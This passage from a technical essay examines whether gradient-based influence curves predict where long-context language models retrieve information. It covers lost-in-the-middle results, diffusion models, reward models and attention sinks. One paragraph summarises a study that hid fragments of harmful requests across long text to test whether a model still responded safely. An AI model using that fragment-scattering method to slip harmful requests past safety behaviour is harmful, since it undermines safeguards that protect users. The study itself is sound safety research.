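| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −32 | −56 |

Each condition had only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. The type of filler made a much larger difference. At 64,000 tokens, an older model, MiMo-v2-Flash, lost 88 points when the filler was solved problems but gained 2 when it was unrelated prose. The length and the two positions were the same for both fillers, so a single average influence curve for the model could not have predicted both results.

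In the five older models, 76 percent of the wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22 percent when it was at the end. Adding a second copy of the target problem at the end brought accuracy to within 4 points of the end-position level for all nine models at 8,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unsolved problems may interfere with the target problem. A model that solves a filler problem may still have the information in the target problem but fail to identify which problem it is supposed to solve.

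Other measures may not show a dip either. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) spread fragments of harmful requests through 16,000 tokens of text. The position of the fragments had little effect on how often GPT-oss-120b responded safely. But a safe response does not show that the model found the fragments, so this is weak evidence about retrieval.

There is less evidence for the newest models. Zhang and colleagues found no needle tests or other established long-context benchmarks in the main results tables for the four releases above. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* notes that the technical report for Kimi K3, which came after Kimi-K2.6, gives benchmark scores at a million tokens but does not break down recall by position.

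### Steadily falling accuracy, U-shaped gradients

Unlike these studies, *Masks Can Be Distracting* measured influence and accuracy in the same models, and found that the two did not match. It tested two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and two ordinary language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, all with seven or eight billion parameters. LLaDA was trained from scratch, while Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5.

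The models had to work out a rule, such as choosing the adjective from three words, from examples and apply it to a new case at the end of the prompt. In the accuracy test, 10 relevant examples formed one block among 40 examples of a different rule, about numbers. The researchers moved the block and left the order of the other examples unchanged. They used 16 combinations of rules, with 1,000 test questions each.

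In both diffusion models, accuracy fell steadily as the block moved away from the question, with no strong recovery at the start. The gradient norms, however, formed a U in all four models. Judging by the gradients, the diffusion models should have used examples at the start better than those in the middle. The early peak is also hard to attribute to a causal mask, because diffusion models do not have one.

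A third diffusion model, LLaDA-MoE-Base, had almost the same accuracy wherever the block was, but its gradients still peaked at both ends. Accuracy and gradients matched better for text near the question. When the researchers moved the question to the middle of the prompt, the diffusion models' accuracy and gradients were both highest close to it.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The gradients came from the shuffled prompts described earlier, not from prompts with a block, so on average four out of five examples at any position were irrelevant. The gradients were also rescaled so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest became 1. Scores of 100, 101 and 103 then look the same as scores of 1, 34 and 100, so we can't tell how large the early peak was. And the prompts fit within Dream's training length of 2,048 tokens. Measuring unscaled gradients with the relevant examples in a block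 would make the comparison fairer.

The study contains another mismatch that does not depend on the position of the examples. Diffusion models receive mask tokens as placeholders for the text they are to generate. The researchers added more of these than the answer needed:

| Model | Average scaled gradient, mask tokens | Average scaled gradient, other tokens | Loss of accuracy from extra masks |
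|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Base | 0.234 | 0.005 | 23 points |
| LLaDA-Instruct | 0.220 | 0.017 | 27 points |
| Dream-Base | 0.282 | 0.005 | 6 points |
| Dream-Instruct | 0.144 | 0.018 | 8 points |

Dream-Base had the highest gradients for mask tokens but lost the least accuracy. The comparison is rough because the number of masks varies between these figures. Still, the gradients correctly showed that the models were sensitive to the masks, though not how much the masks would reduce accuracy.

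### Does attention neglect the important tokens?

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) report a mismatch between two scores, which they use to explain wrong answers. They studied reward models, which judge other models' responses. With contexts of 4,000 tokens or more, the reward models' accuracy often fell below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two responses.

To investigate, they used a synthetic task whose texts contain both supporting and interfering facts. One score measures attention. For each head, it gives the fraction of a fact's tokens that are among the $k$ most attended tokens in the text, and the researchers average this over all heads. They call the other score integrated gradients:

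$$I_\ell = \sum_h \left| A_{h,\ell}^{\mathsf T} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,\ell}} \right|$$

Here $A_{h,\ell}$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the correct answer, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The formula multiplies attention by its gradient. Despite its name, it does not average gradients along a path from a baseline, as the method described earlier does.

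Some tokens scored high on this measure, but less meaningful text received more attention. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gives wrong answers because it attends too little to the tokens that matter.

A low value on either score does not establish that a model will miss information. The second score includes the attention weight as a factor, so a token that receives no attention scores zero. Suppose a supporting fact has an attention weight of 0.02 and a derivative of 5, while a filler token has a weight of 0.40 and a derivative of 0.05. The fact scores 0.10 and the filler 0.02, although the filler gets twenty times the attention. A model that works well could produce these numbers, for example if the filler token is an attention sink. Averaging over all heads can also hide a few heads that specialise in finding facts.

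When the model answers wrongly, the loss on the correct answer shows which tokens could change the probability of that answer, but not which tokens led to the wrong one. Taking absolute values also removes whether more attention would help or harm. The wrong judgments have other possible causes too. Tang and colleagues report that reward models often break the required output format in long contexts, or give a verdict that contradicts their own explanation.

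A better way to test their conclusion would be to increase the model's attention to the supporting facts and check whether its answers improve. Increasing attention in this way corrected most of the wrong answers to the maths problems discussed earlier, so too little attention can cause errors, at least where a model has misread or overlooked a word.

### Average influence and use on demand

Even a perfectly accurate influence curve could fail to predict retrieval, because the curve averages over many texts and a question concerns only one. Suppose the answer lies in the middle tenth of 1 text out of 100. Model A finds the answer, and the middle tenth has 60 percent of the influence in that text and 4 percent in each of the other 99. Model B misses the answer, and the middle tenth has 4 percent in all 100 texts. The averages for the middle tenth are then close, at 4.56 percent for Model A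 and 4 percent for Model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the middle tenth in the relevant text | 60% | 4% |
| Influence of the middle tenth in the other 99 texts | 4% | 4% |
| Average over all texts | 4.56% | 4% |
| Finds the answer | yes | no |

The two average curves would look almost identical. Averaging only over texts with the answer in the middle tenth would show the difference. *Short-Context Dominance* found that most next-token predictions need little distant text, so an average over ordinary text is likely to hide such differences too.

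*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) similarly argues that the dip in accuracy for information in the middle of a long input doesn't make the middle the right part to cut, as some people infer. The model may still use that text, even if less reliably, and the answer may be in the part that is cut.

Accuracy also depends on how strong the competing answers are. Suppose a relevant statement adds 5 to the logit of the correct answer when it is at the start of the text, 3 when it is in the middle and 6 when it is at the end. Without the statement, a wrong answer leads by some margin:

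| Lead of the wrong answer | Statement at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | wrong | right |
| 5.5 | wrong | wrong | right |

At each position, the statement has the same influence in all three rows, but accuracy is perfect in the first row, U-shaped in the second and limited to the end in the third. This may partly explain why MiMo-v2-Flash coped with unrelated prose but not with solved maths problems, which supply plausible wrong answers. It does not explain why accuracy became worse at the start than in the middle when the window was nearly full, which would require the contributions themselves to change.

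High accuracy can also hide a preference for certain positions. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, trained models from scratch to recall lists of 64 nouns in any order. When the models also had to recall just the last few words, the accuracy of two GPT-2 models became U-shaped, with the lowest accuracy in the middle of the list. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters still recalled nearly every word, but it tended to begin with words from the start or end of the list.

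### Changing the curve and measuring accuracy

To test whether low influence causes a model to miss information, researchers would have to change its influence curve and measure accuracy at each position before and after. Salvatore and colleagues did something close to this by disrupting the attention sinks in their trained models. This eliminated the primacy effect and impaired recall of the whole list, but not of the last few words. The first tokens evidently matter for recalling the whole list. However, because they intervened on attention, their result does not show whether a gradient curve would have predicted the damage.

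*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports a different outcome for very small models. Training them to predict only the answer, instead of every token, cut the first token's share of attention from 31.6 to 4.9 percent. Recall hardly changed, going from 32.0 to 33.3 percent. However, picking a value from the text at random would have scored 25 percent, so recall had little room to fall.

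Another way to compare the two curves is to track both during further training. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B as it trained on long texts. In inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model initially predicted answers particularly poorly when the needle was 30 to 80 percent of the way through. This deficit shrank considerably with training. Computing influence curves at the same stages would show whether the dip in influence shrank too, although training also changes much else about the model.

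A more direct experiment could weaken the attention outputs of trained models by a fifth. Herasimchyk and colleagues found that this change shifted influence from the start of the text towards the end. Researchers could then ask the models questions whose answers lie at ten different positions, keeping the filler the same. The questions should be hard enough that accuracy is well below 100 percent. Researchers should also measure influence on these prompts, both for the whole text and for the relevant passage alone.

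If influence determines accuracy, the model should become less accurate when the answer is near the start of the input and more accurate when it is near the end, with the largest changes where influence changed most. The intervention might also damage the model overall, so the researchers would need to test the modified model with only the relevant passage as input. An equal loss of accuracy at every position would point to this damage. If the influence curve shifted clearly but accuracy at each position stayed the same, the curve would be a poor predictor of what the model can retrieve.
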